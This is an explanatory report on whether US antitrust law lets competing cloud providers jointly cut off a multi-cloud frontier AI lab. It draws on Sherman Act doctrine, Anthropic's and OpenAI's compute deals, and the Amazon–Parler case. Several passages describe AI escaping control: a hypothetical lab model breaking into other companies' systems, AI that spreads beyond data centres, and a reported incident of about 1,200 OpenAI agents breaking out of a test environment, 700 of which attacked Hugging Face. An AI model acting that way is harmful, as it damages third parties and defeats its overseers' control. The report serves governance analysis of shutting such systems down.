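# Multi-cloud AI companies and the antitrust limits on a joint shutdown by their compute providers

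## Why stopping an AI company may take several competitors, and what antitrust law forbids

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, called frontier labs, rent much of their computing power from other firms. The largest labs rent from several competing suppliers at once. If a model had to be stopped and its developer could not or would not stop it, the suppliers could turn off the machines, but each controls only some of them. Stopping the model completely might require competitors to agree to cut off the same customer. Such an agreement could violate antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. In the United States, companies that make an illegal agreement may have to pay three times the loss they cause, and in the clearest cases people can go to prison.

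Suppose a lab's model is breaking into other companies' computer systems, and the lab has lost control of it or disputes that anything is wrong. Copies of the model run in the data centres of three competing cloud providers. One provider closes the lab's account in the morning, and by evening the lab has moved the work it ran there to the other two.

AI developers can often stop their own systems, but others must be able to stop them too, because a developer may discover a problem too late. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how institutions halt dangerous machines, describes a case in which the developer could act. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the lab Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The following month, about 1,200 AI agents (programs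 that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI, another frontier lab, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face shut the attack down by itself without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that the agents were its own.

### What a compute provider can turn off

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) defines compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for developing and deploying AI. Some are general cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, while others specialise in renting out AI chips. Their data centres hold tens of thousands of these chips, and most developers would rather rent this capacity than pay to build it. Customers usually bring their own software and decide what the machines do. The definition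 also covers companies that mainly supply themselves, but only a provider with outside customers can cut a customer off.

Customers rent these machines to train models and to run them. Training is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using it after its main training is over, as when a chatbot shortens an email. A provider that cuts off training prevents or delays a future model but leaves existing ones in service. If it cuts off inference, the copies on its machines go out of service, but a finished model is a set of files that its owner can load onto machines elsewhere.

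Multi-cloud means spreading one customer's workloads over two or more compute providers. Anthropic and OpenAI both buy computing power from more than one provider. Some customers train models with one provider and run them with another, while others keep spare capacity so that they can move work between providers. A suspension by one provider has less effect if the customer can easily move its work to another.

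According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems that stay inside data centres is relatively straightforward, but a system that has spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop. Heim and colleagues say providers could enforce government rules by refusing an unlicensed model or disabling a system that behaves like a computer worm. They acknowledge that stronger oversight could affect competition among providers, but expect the effect to be small because the rules would apply only to very large workloads.

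That expectation concerns duties that a government imposes. As of October 2026, Perez found no AI-specific American law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The June directive was an export-control measure. If an authority could order each provider to stop, the providers would not need to agree among themselves. Without such an order, they must decide for themselves, and they may know little. Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic hardware data can probably show whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing power it has used. Learning finer details, such as whether the customer ran a particular safety test, requires access to its code and data. A worried provider might therefore want to ask a competitor what it has seen, but antitrust risk begins with such conversations.

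### Three questions about one suspension

Whether a provider may cut off a customer is really three questions. A restaurant that buys fish from three wholesalers can illustrate them.

The contract determines whether a wholesaler can stop delivering to a restaurant that has not paid. What matters is which events allow a suspension, how much notice the wholesaler must give, and whether it must give the restaurant time to put things right. A wholesaler that stops without a right to do so may have to pay damages for breach of contract.

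Antitrust law almost always lets the wholesaler drop the restaurant on its own initiative, perhaps because the owner is rude to the drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, traces this freedom to a Supreme Court ruling that a private trader may "exercise his own independent discretion" about whom to deal with.

Antitrust law is much stricter when all three wholesalers meet and agree to drop the restaurant, even if each had a good reason to stop supplying it and a contract that allowed this.

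A compute provider might breach its contract by suspending a customer without breaking any antitrust rule. But if three providers agree to suspend a customer together, they might break antitrust law even if each has a clear contractual right to suspend. The result would be a joint suspension, in which two or more providers agree to halt service to one customer or one kind of workload.

### Agreements: Section 1

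Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago limited this ban to unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would forbid a great deal of ordinary business, since most contracts restrain somebody. The FTC gives the example of two people forming a partnership, which in a sense restrains trade but may not do so unreasonably, and so may be lawful.

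A violation of Section 1 requires an agreement. Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*, a summary of court decisions, says the section covers only concerted action, not what one business does by itself. The agreement can be written or spoken, or a court can infer it from what the firms did.

Parallel conduct, meaning similar acts by competitors who have not agreed on them, is not in itself an antitrust violation. Petrol stations in one neighbourhood may all raise their prices on the same day, and as the FTC explains, they may simply be responding to the same rise in crude oil prices. If the operators talked and agreed on a common plan, the same price rise may be a violation. Evidence of an agreement is often circumstantial, such as identical contract terms that independent business reasons cannot explain. Discussions between competitors can also draw scrutiny, and the FTC's list of risky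 topics includes capacity and the identity of customers. Two compute providers that discussed cutting off a lab would probably touch on both.

Once there is an agreement, a court has to decide how closely to examine it. Under the per se rule, courts treat some kinds of agreement as illegal without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Two bakeries that agree on the price of a loaf cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. The rule also covers agreements to divide markets or rig bids.

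Agreements to limit supply are also legally risky, because less supply usually means higher prices. The FTC treats a plain agreement to restrict output as just as illegal as price fixing. It alleged an unlawful restriction of output when a group of oil importers agreed to stop importing or selling lubricants in Puerto Rico, even though their aim was partly political, as they wanted the legislature to repeal an environmental fee. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) warns that an agreement among AI labs to pause development could readily look like an output restriction too, and the pending case *Buist v. Anthropic* concerns an alleged slowdown agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) distinguishes an agreement to pause from voluntary pausing, which raises little antitrust concern.

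Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. For example, two small builders might bid together for a school that neither could build alone. They give up the chance to bid against each other, but the town gains a bidder. According to Justia's summary of *Realcomp II v. FTC*, the challenger can point to the firms' market power (roughly, their ability to raise prices or withhold supply without losing the business to rivals) and to the anticompetitive nature of the restraint. The firms must then offer a justification, which has to be a benefit to competition. Public safety does not obviously qualify, which is a serious difficulty for anyone defending a joint suspension.

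A group boycott is an agreement among firms not to deal with another firm. In an FTC example, a purchasing manager has a supplier that delivers late and ignores phone calls, and hears that other companies have dropped it. The manager can drop it too, so long as the decision is not part of an agreement with competitors to stop dealing with the supplier. The FTC says such an agreement "may be" illegal, especially if the group has market power. Courts condemn some boycotts under the per se rule and examine others under the rule of reason. Many of the FTC's examples involve money or shutting out a rival. In one, a group of trial lawyers refused to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia raised their fees. Boycotts for other reasons can also be illegal if they restrict competition and lack a business justification.

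These rules fit a joint suspension awkwardly. The providers would not be trying to raise prices, but the suspension would work only if the customer had no other provider to turn to, and antitrust law exists largely to protect customers from that situation.

### One firm acting alone: Section 2

A refusal to deal is one firm's own decision not to supply another. Section 1 does not cover such a decision, but Section 2 can, because it forbids monopolizing or trying to monopolize, which a firm can do alone. Being a monopolist is not in itself illegal, and even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. But a refusal may be illegal if it helps the monopolist keep its monopoly or win another.

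The FTC's example is a 1950s case in which a town's only newspaper refused to carry advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. The newspaper monitored the station's broadcasts to identify those businesses. The Supreme Court found that the policy strengthened the newspaper's position in local advertising and threatened to eliminate the station.

The law is least settled where a monopolist refuses to supply a competitor. A monopolist generally has no duty to do so, but a firm with market power needs a legitimate business reason if it stops supplying a rival or refuses to sell the rival something it sells to others. Some compute providers build their own AI models, so a customer they cut off may also be a competitor. Such a provider would want a good record of its reasons. Still, Section 2 generally restricts a provider acting alone much less than Section 1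 restricts several providers acting together.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case. Collins (2022), in teaching materials for a Georgetown Law course, sorts them by what each can seek, and the FTC gives a similar account.

| Plaintiff | What it can seek |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Criminal penalties under federal law; court orders to stop the conduct |
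| FTC | Orders to stop, from its own administrative process or a federal court; in some cases money for consumers |
| State attorneys general | Court orders; damages on behalf of residents; criminal penalties under state law |
| Private businesses and individuals | Court orders; treble damages |

Criminal violations of the Sherman Act carry fines of up to $100 million for a corporation, and fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors typically reserve criminal cases for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing, so a joint suspension done openly for safety reasons would be an unusual target. Private suits look like the larger risk, since businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases.

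Private plaintiffs also have a strong incentive to sue. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, anyone injured in their "business or property" by an antitrust violation recovers treble damages, which are three times the proven loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. A bakery that proves a flour cartel cost it $100,000 recovers $300,000 and its legal costs. Plaintiffs generally have four years to sue. A lab that lost all its computing power could lose far more than the bakery, and its customers might try to sue as well.

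The plaintiffs also act independently, so if the Justice Department reviews a plan and decides not to challenge it, a state or the customer can still sue. Friendly officials can reduce this risk by explaining how they read the law, but they cannot remove it by themselves.

The Justice Department and the FTC currently offer little guidance on collaboration among competitors. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines, which dated from 2000. They asked the public in February 2026 what new guidance should cover, and according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they were still working on an update in July. Felstead argues that this sort of uncertainty deters companies even from collaborations that a court would allow.

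Experts disagree about how much new law is necessary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust specialists in November whether AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption from Congress, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber asked only about AI firms restraining themselves, not about suppliers jointly cutting off a customer against its will.

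## Anthropic and OpenAI: how many providers would have to act

The number of providers that would have to join a cut-off depends on the lab and on what they want it to stop doing. A single provider might be able to halt one training run, but taking a finished model out of service could require half a dozen, several of which compete with the lab and with each other.

### Anthropic's suppliers

In the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 for its public share sale, Anthropic reported that it had promised its main compute providers minimum payments of $121.3 billion (Google), $110.0 billion (Amazon) and $44.9 billion (Microsoft). Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but only after the providers deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The Google minimum had been $114.5 billion a week earlier, according to Rijo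 (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. By the final prospectus, the Microsoft minimum had risen to $47.2 billion, according to the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can leave any of these three contracts only if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers. These terms limit the customer, while other clauses determine when a provider may suspend service, like those Amazon relied on against the social network Parler in 2021. But a provider that cut Anthropic off without the right to do so might commit the kind of breach that lets Anthropic leave the rest of the contract.

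The fourth big supplier is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs data centres and develops the Grok AI models. Its first deal with Anthropic, in May 2026, was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two companies had expanded it to as much as $120.5 billion, with terms running into 2029. Anthropic may never spend that much. According to Zinner, the agreements' fixed initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice. This right to cancel would be of little use to anyone trying to stop a dangerous model the same day.

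Anthropic also buys compute from Nscale and Lambda, two clouds that specialise in AI chips (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) describes as essentially setting up its own data centres.

These sites are Anthropic's own only in a loose sense. Outside partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment from the chip company Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years. Amazon could not close such a site by suspending Anthropic's cloud account. The company that runs the building might be able to, and so might Broadcom if its lease allowed it. Anthropic Direct therefore moves some of the power to shut off Anthropic's compute from the cloud providers to other firms,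 and Anthropic still does not hold all of that power.

### Dividing up the money

The three cloud minimums add up to $276.2 billion. The yearly averages below are Sean's, and they spread each minimum evenly over its contract.

| Provider | Minimum | Share of the three | Left with the other two if it stops | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 44% | $154.9 billion (56%) | $16.5 billion |
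| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 40% | $166.2 billion (60%) | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 16% | $231.3 billion (84%) | $6.7 billion |

No single cloud accounts for half of the total, but any two account for more than half. If Google and Amazon both stopped, only Microsoft's 16 percent would remain. Amazon's 40 percent would remain if Google and Microsoft stopped, and Google's 44 percent would remain if Amazon and Microsoft stopped. Using the later figure of $47.2 billion for Microsoft changes each share by less than one percentage point.

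On these numbers, a joint suspension looks necessary, but even all three clouds acting together would not be enough. Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and the three clouds' share was $276.2 billion, or about 31 percent. The total has since reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

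However, the committed dollars do not measure current capacity. Of the $900.9 billion, only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and some of the rest falls due as late as 2045. The Microsoft contract began only in November 2026. Some of the capacity may never exist. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies $213.8 billion of commitments that either carry termination rights or depend on conditions, such as whether the supplier can raise the money to build. For instance, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

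The totals can be badly misleading, since SpaceX does not appear in the table but would be the largest of the four providers by yearly payments. Anthropic expected to pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once all the capacity was running, which was due to happen in December 2026. The yearly averages for Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to about $34 billion. On this measure, SpaceX has 52 percent of the four-provider total, Google 23 percent, Amazon 15 percent and Microsoft 9 percent.

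This measure is also crude. It compares full payments to SpaceX with minimum payments to the clouds, Anthropic's cloud spending probably starts low and rises, and prices differ. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure. It paid significantly more for this than for comparable long-term capacity, so that half of the bill bought less than half of the computing power. Anthropic did not name the seller, but SpaceX took in about $5.0 billion that quarter from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If these were the same payments, SpaceX, which is not one of the three clouds in the calculation, supplied a large part of the computing power Anthropic used that quarter.

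To judge whether it could stop Anthropic by itself, a provider would need to know how many working chips each of Anthropic's providers had that week. Anthropic knows this, but its providers probably do not, and it would be legally risky for them to ask each other.

### OpenAI's move away from Azure alone

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider through Azure. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

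OpenAI already had other suppliers. Oracle began providing capacity in 2024, and the specialist cloud CoreWeave and then Google signed contracts in 2025. In November 2025, OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon. In November 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that TensorWave, another specialist cloud, would supply 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, using AMD chips. (Data centres are usually measured by the electricity they can draw.) Some of these deals are stated in dollars and others in megawatts, and they cover different, overlapping years, so they do not support percentages like those in Anthropic's prospectus.

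Microsoft kept an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models even after OpenAI could rent computing power from anyone. The two companies ended that exclusivity on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products.

OpenAI then made a deal with Google Cloud in October, which gave it arrangements with all three big American cloud providers, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Haranas (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* that Oracle's online marketplace also carries OpenAI's products.

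While the exclusive right lasted, Microsoft could have ended sales of OpenAI's models through the big clouds by itself, though OpenAI would still have sold directly to its own customers. At least four companies would now have to act to end those cloud sales. The number of providers that would have to turn something off may differ from the number of sellers, because readers can't tell from a marketplace listing whose machines run the model. But a business that loses access to an OpenAI model through one cloud can now often buy it through another.

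### Could one provider stop a lab?

A single provider probably cannot stop a multi-cloud lab from running a finished model, but it may well be able to stop a training run.

The chips working on a training run constantly exchange results and need very fast connections, so developers tend to keep a run in one data centre or a few closely linked ones, which may all belong to the same provider. Anthropic calls Amazon Web Services its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in an announcement published by its investor GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. If the run causing concern were on Amazon's machines, Amazon could halt it without talking to a competitor or needing an antitrust exemption.

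The lab would then try to resume the run somewhere else. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so Anthropic might lose only hours of work, unless the copies were in storage that Amazon had also closed. Switching to different chips would be harder. Google rents out its own chips, called TPUs, Amazon has designed one called Trainium, and most other providers use graphics processors from Nvidia or AMD. A program tuned for one kind of chip may run slowly on another, or not at all, until engineers adapt it.

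Anthropic is unusually well prepared for this. It uses all four kinds of chip and has built software that assigns work to chips and providers. This took "years of significant investment to build", the company told investors in a passage Forlini quotes, and the differences between the chips still cause trouble. In September 2025 Anthropic traced some poor answers from its model Claude to a fault in the software that translates programs for Google's TPUs. A lab that had used only Nvidia chips would face a much longer delay if the only spare machines were TPUs.

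If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, there might be no spare machines to make up for the loss. Anthropic pays extra for short-term capacity because demand exceeds what it has booked in advance, which suggests that it has few idle chips. Amazon could not necessarily provide the replacement capacity, since it has other customers and its own models to run. A single provider might therefore do Anthropic a lot of damage by withdrawing, at least for some months.

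A provider acting alone could damage a lab without stopping a particular workload, because the lab decides what to give up. A lab that lost 44 percent of its machines overnight could slow down its free service, postpone some experiments and keep running the model that had alarmed the provider. A single provider can be sure of stopping a workload only if all of it runs on that provider's machines.

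Finished models are much easier to spread across several clouds, and an Amazon outage on 20 October 2025 was a rough test of whether doing so keeps them running. A software fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted many websites and apps for much of the day. The AI search company Perplexity went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed the Amazon outage. CNBC reported that week that the outage had not affected Claude and credited Anthropic's use of several clouds.

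The outage was a mild test, because Amazon lost only parts of one region for hours while its data centres elsewhere kept working. A deliberate suspension would cover every region and last until somebody lifted it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has also grown since then from about $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion, and the company may have less spare capacity now than in 2025. Still, the outage makes it hard to believe that Amazon alone could take Claude out of service today.

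Some frontier labs have no outside provider that could shut them down. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing from May 2026 in which the company says it is training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site while renting some of its capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX could therefore cut Anthropic off from that capacity, but no cloud company could stop Grok 5's training at that site. If the suppliers of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to halt all of their customers' large training runs, a court would surely notice that the suppliers could continue their own unless the agreement covered those too.

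### What a provider can see

A provider that wants to stop one dangerous workload, rather than a customer's whole account, must first identify that workload. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably tell training from inference, but newer training methods have probably made this harder. Labs now do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the model based on how well it did. The attempts are inference, so a training run can look partly like a service answering its users when seen from outside.

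Providers can see more of a lab's business than of its models. Many companies buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, and these sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic warned investors that this gives the providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate", and that they might also learn about its computing needs and use that knowledge to compete with it. Very little of this information would help an engineer work out whether a model had started attacking other computers.

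Even with access to the code and the logs, OpenAI needed four days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack. A provider with only billing data and electricity readings would probably have taken longer. Each provider also sees only its own machines. If a lab trains a model with one provider and runs copies with three others, none of the four can see all of the lab's activity unless they share information.

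### Suppliers that compete with the lab and own part of it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply both labs, sell their own AI models, and own shares in at least one of the labs. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4 percent. Amazon's share would rise to 23.6 percent if it converted all its loans to Anthropic into shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI in February 2026.

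More suppliers bought shares when Anthropic went public. Anthropic (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC as the buyers of a further $26.0 billion worth. Each agreed to buy "severally and not jointly", so it was responsible only for its own purchase. Their participation in the same share sale is therefore not evidence that they have agreed on anything about supply.

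The suppliers' shares give them very little control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their class of stock as having no voting rights except where the law requires them. Their contracts give them more leverage. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing from its suppliers and over what happens if it does not pay its rent, but adds that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Google, for example, still has $10 billion of conditional financing on offer, so it could create difficulties for Anthropic without interfering with its compute.

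These connections give the providers mixed motives. At the offer price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. A suspension that crippled Anthropic would destroy some of that value, and the providers would also lose rent and the fees they keep when they resell Claude. They are therefore unlikely to suspend service for trivial reasons, but they may also be slow to act when the reasons are good.

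However, a shutdown would force some of Anthropic's customers to find another model, and Google would want to sell them Gemini. Anthropic told investors that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or reduce. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments when she chaired the FTC, said in November 2026 that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

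The plaintiffs in *Bryant v. Microsoft* base an antitrust claim on a supplier also being a competitor. Anthropic could make a similar complaint if its three cloud providers jointly suspended its service, since all three sell rival models. Even if the providers acted only because they feared what Anthropic's model would do, Google would have trouble convincing a jury of that if it signed up Anthropic's former customers for Gemini the following week.

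## Amazon and Parler, 2021: one provider acting alone

In January 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS) cut off Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Parler had no other host, so Amazon could take it offline without anyone else's agreement. Parler accused Amazon of conspiracy and breach of contract, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service.

### From the riot to the shutdown

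*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), by Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, recounts the dispute between Parler and AWS. Parler had rented its servers from AWS since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. AWS said it had repeatedly warned Parler about violent posts. On 6 January, supporters of President Trump rioted at the US Capitol. Two days later Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, and Parler said installations of its app then rose by 355 percent. Parler acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

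Apple and Google acted against Parler before AWS did, according to a timeline in *Sen. Lee, Rep. Buck Question Big Tech CEOs on Actions Against Parler* (2021), from Sen. Mike Lee's office. On 8 January, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to fix its moderation, and Google removed the app from its Play Store. On 9 January, Apple removed the app from the App Store, and AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account just before midnight on 10 January because Parler posed "a very real risk to public safety".

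The app stores had cut off new downloads of Parler, but people who already had the app could still use it. When Amazon suspended Parler, Parler lost its servers and stopped working for everyone.

A week later, Parler put up a page with a statement from its chief executive, using a company called DDoS-Guard (Lanxon and Thomson, 2021, *Parler reappears, but its full return could take some time*). The network came back on 15 February, five weeks after the suspension, without its users' old posts (SiliconANGLE, 2021, *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host*). The new host was SkySilk. At least six others had reportedly turned Parler down (Competition Policy International, *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*).

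### Why the judge left Parler offline

Parler sued on the morning of 11 January and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have made AWS restore the service during the case. Rothstein denied the request on 21 January. By then Parler had been down for ten days, so the suspension had already had much of its effect before any judge ruled on it.

Parler's antitrust claim alleged that Amazon had dropped it to help Twitter, which had similar posts and kept its service. The claim did not concern Apple or Google. AWS had signed a hosting deal with Twitter in December 2020, which made the theory seem more plausible. But AWS was not yet hosting Twitter's main service, so it had no such service to suspend. An Amazon executive also swore that, to the executive's knowledge, the two companies had never discussed Parler, and that AWS policy barred discussing one customer with another.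 Rothstein called Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight" and found no evidence that the two companies had acted together.

The contract claim failed because Parler relied on the wrong clause, one that gave it 30 days to fix a breach. The next clause let AWS end the contract immediately if AWS had the right to suspend service, and any breach gave it that right. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules. A third claim, that Amazon had wrongfully interfered with Parler's business, failed largely for the same reasons.

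Rothstein also considered how an injunction would affect the public, and she refused to make AWS host violent content so soon after the riot. A compute provider could make a similar argument if a lab asked a judge to make the provider switch a dangerous model back on. However, Rothstein was deciding whether to grant an emergency order, and public safety can count against such an order without being a defence to an antitrust claim.

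The ruling has limited weight because it came from one trial judge, before Parler could obtain Amazon's internal documents, and Rothstein said she was not dismissing the claims. Parler dropped the federal case on 2 March and filed a new one in Washington state court within hours, according to MyNorthwest's *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court* (2021). The new case was moved to federal court, but Rothstein sent it back to state court, as The Chronicle's *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court* reported.

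### When similar timing becomes evidence of an agreement

Three large companies acted against Parler in three days. Senator Mike Lee and Representative Ken Buck wrote to the companies' chief executives that this created "the appearance of close coordination". That appearance would not have been enough to win an antitrust case, or even to avoid dismissal.

Rothstein cited *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which consumers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The companies had stayed out, but each had an obvious reason to prefer its own territory. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy are not enough.

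Lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". One is conduct that would make no business sense for a firm unless its competitors did the same. Others include a shared motive to conspire and unusual contact between the firms shortly before they acted. No single factor is decisive, and courts ask whether the evidence as a whole points to an agreement rather than separate decisions.

Buck and Lee sent the companies questions seeking this kind of evidence. They asked whether the companies had been in contact beforehand, told each other their plans, or arranged the order of their announcements. A yes to the last question would have been very damaging, because companies that decide separately have no need to arrange who goes first.

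Apple (2021) replied that it had decided independently, without consulting Google or Amazon. It had sent Parler its 24-hour warning privately, but *The Federalist*, a conservative magazine, reported it, so Google could have learned about it from the news. Google (2021) also denied any coordination and said it had warned or removed nearly 1,500 apps in the past year under the same policy. These denials come from the companies under suspicion, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But the riot gave all three companies a reason to act that week, and each could defend its decision without mentioning the others.

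Compute providers might find it harder to show that they acted independently. Google gave up very little by removing Parler's app, and its decision made sense whatever Apple did. A provider that suspended a frontier lab would give up billions of dollars a year, and the lab might move the dangerous work to a competitor. A plaintiff could argue that no provider would do this without knowing that the others would too. The provider's best answer would be a reason to suspend the lab even if no other provider did, such as keeping an attack off its own network or avoiding liability for it. That answer would be stronger if the provider had written the reason down before hearing what its competitors planned.

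Amazon's policy against discussing customers protected it well in the Parler case, but the same policy would stop AWS from asking Google whether a lab's model was also misbehaving on Google's cloud.

### How far one firm's freedom to refuse goes

Parler did not sue under Section 2, which covers firms acting alone, but a lab that competes with its provider might. The usual starting point for such a case is the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Colgate & Co* (1919). Colgate had announced resale prices for its goods and refused to supply shops that charged other prices. The Court held that the Sherman Act allows this unless the manufacturer intends to create or maintain a monopoly.

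In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled against a monopolist that had refused to deal. Otter Tail sold electricity to households in 465 of the 510 towns in its area. When its rights to serve some of the towns expired, those towns voted to run their own electricity systems. They needed to buy power and have it delivered, but Otter Tail owned the only usable lines to some of them. It refused to sell them power or to carry power that others were willing to sell them. The Court found that Otter Tail had used its monopoly to keep out competitors.

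The US Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) concerned two companies that had already been working together. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the other. For years they had sold a popular ticket that was valid on all four. Aspen Skiing then demanded that Highlands accept a much smaller share of the money, turned down every counterproposal and ended the ticket. It would not even sell Highlands lift tickets at full price. One of its executives said, "we will not support our competition". Highlands' market share fell from 20.5 to 13.1 percent in two seasons. A jury found that Aspen Skiing had no valid business reason, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

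The US Supreme Court narrowed these exceptions in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A telecommunications statute required Verizon to share its network with rival phone companies, and Verizon had handled their orders badly. A law firm that used one of the rivals sued under Section 2 and lost. Verizon had never chosen to share its network, so the Court could infer nothing about its motives from the poor service. Verizon also did not sell this kind of access to the public. The Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms. It also declined to endorse the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which some lower courts had made monopolists share things that rivals could not do without.

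How much room this leaves is disputed. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) note that the Court reaffirmed *Trinko* five years later and, some would say, expanded it. A ProMarket article criticizes the Court for reducing *Aspen Skiing* to a theory about past dealing and sacrificed profit. Collins (2014), in an outline for a Yale course, qualifies the *Otter Tail* exception with the word "perhaps".

A cloud provider's supply to a frontier lab looks more like the joint ski ticket in *Aspen Skiing* than like Verizon's network. Amazon chose to supply Anthropic, earns a lot of money from doing so and sells computing power to anyone who can pay. If it stopped supplying Anthropic, it would give up current income, and its own AI models might gain customers. The plaintiff in *Aspen Skiing* won on facts like these.

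The market share Parler alleged probably fell short of a monopoly. It said AWS had a third of the world cloud market, and courts seldom find monopoly power in a share below half. Section 2 also covers attempts to monopolize, but only if there is a dangerous probability that the attempt will succeed. A lab with three other large suppliers would have trouble showing either a monopoly or that probability. Its case would improve if one provider controlled nearly all the spare chips that could run its models, which would put that provider closer to Otter Tail's position as the owner of the power lines. Even then, the lab would have to define a market that a court would accept, and a temporary shortage might not be enough to show monopoly power.

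A provider that did have such power could still refuse for a valid business reason, and evidence that the lab's model was attacking other customers would probably qualify. The provider would look much worse if it rejected every fix the lab offered or kept a similar model of its own running, and worse still if it had celebrated in an email the customers it expected to win.

### What cloud contracts allow

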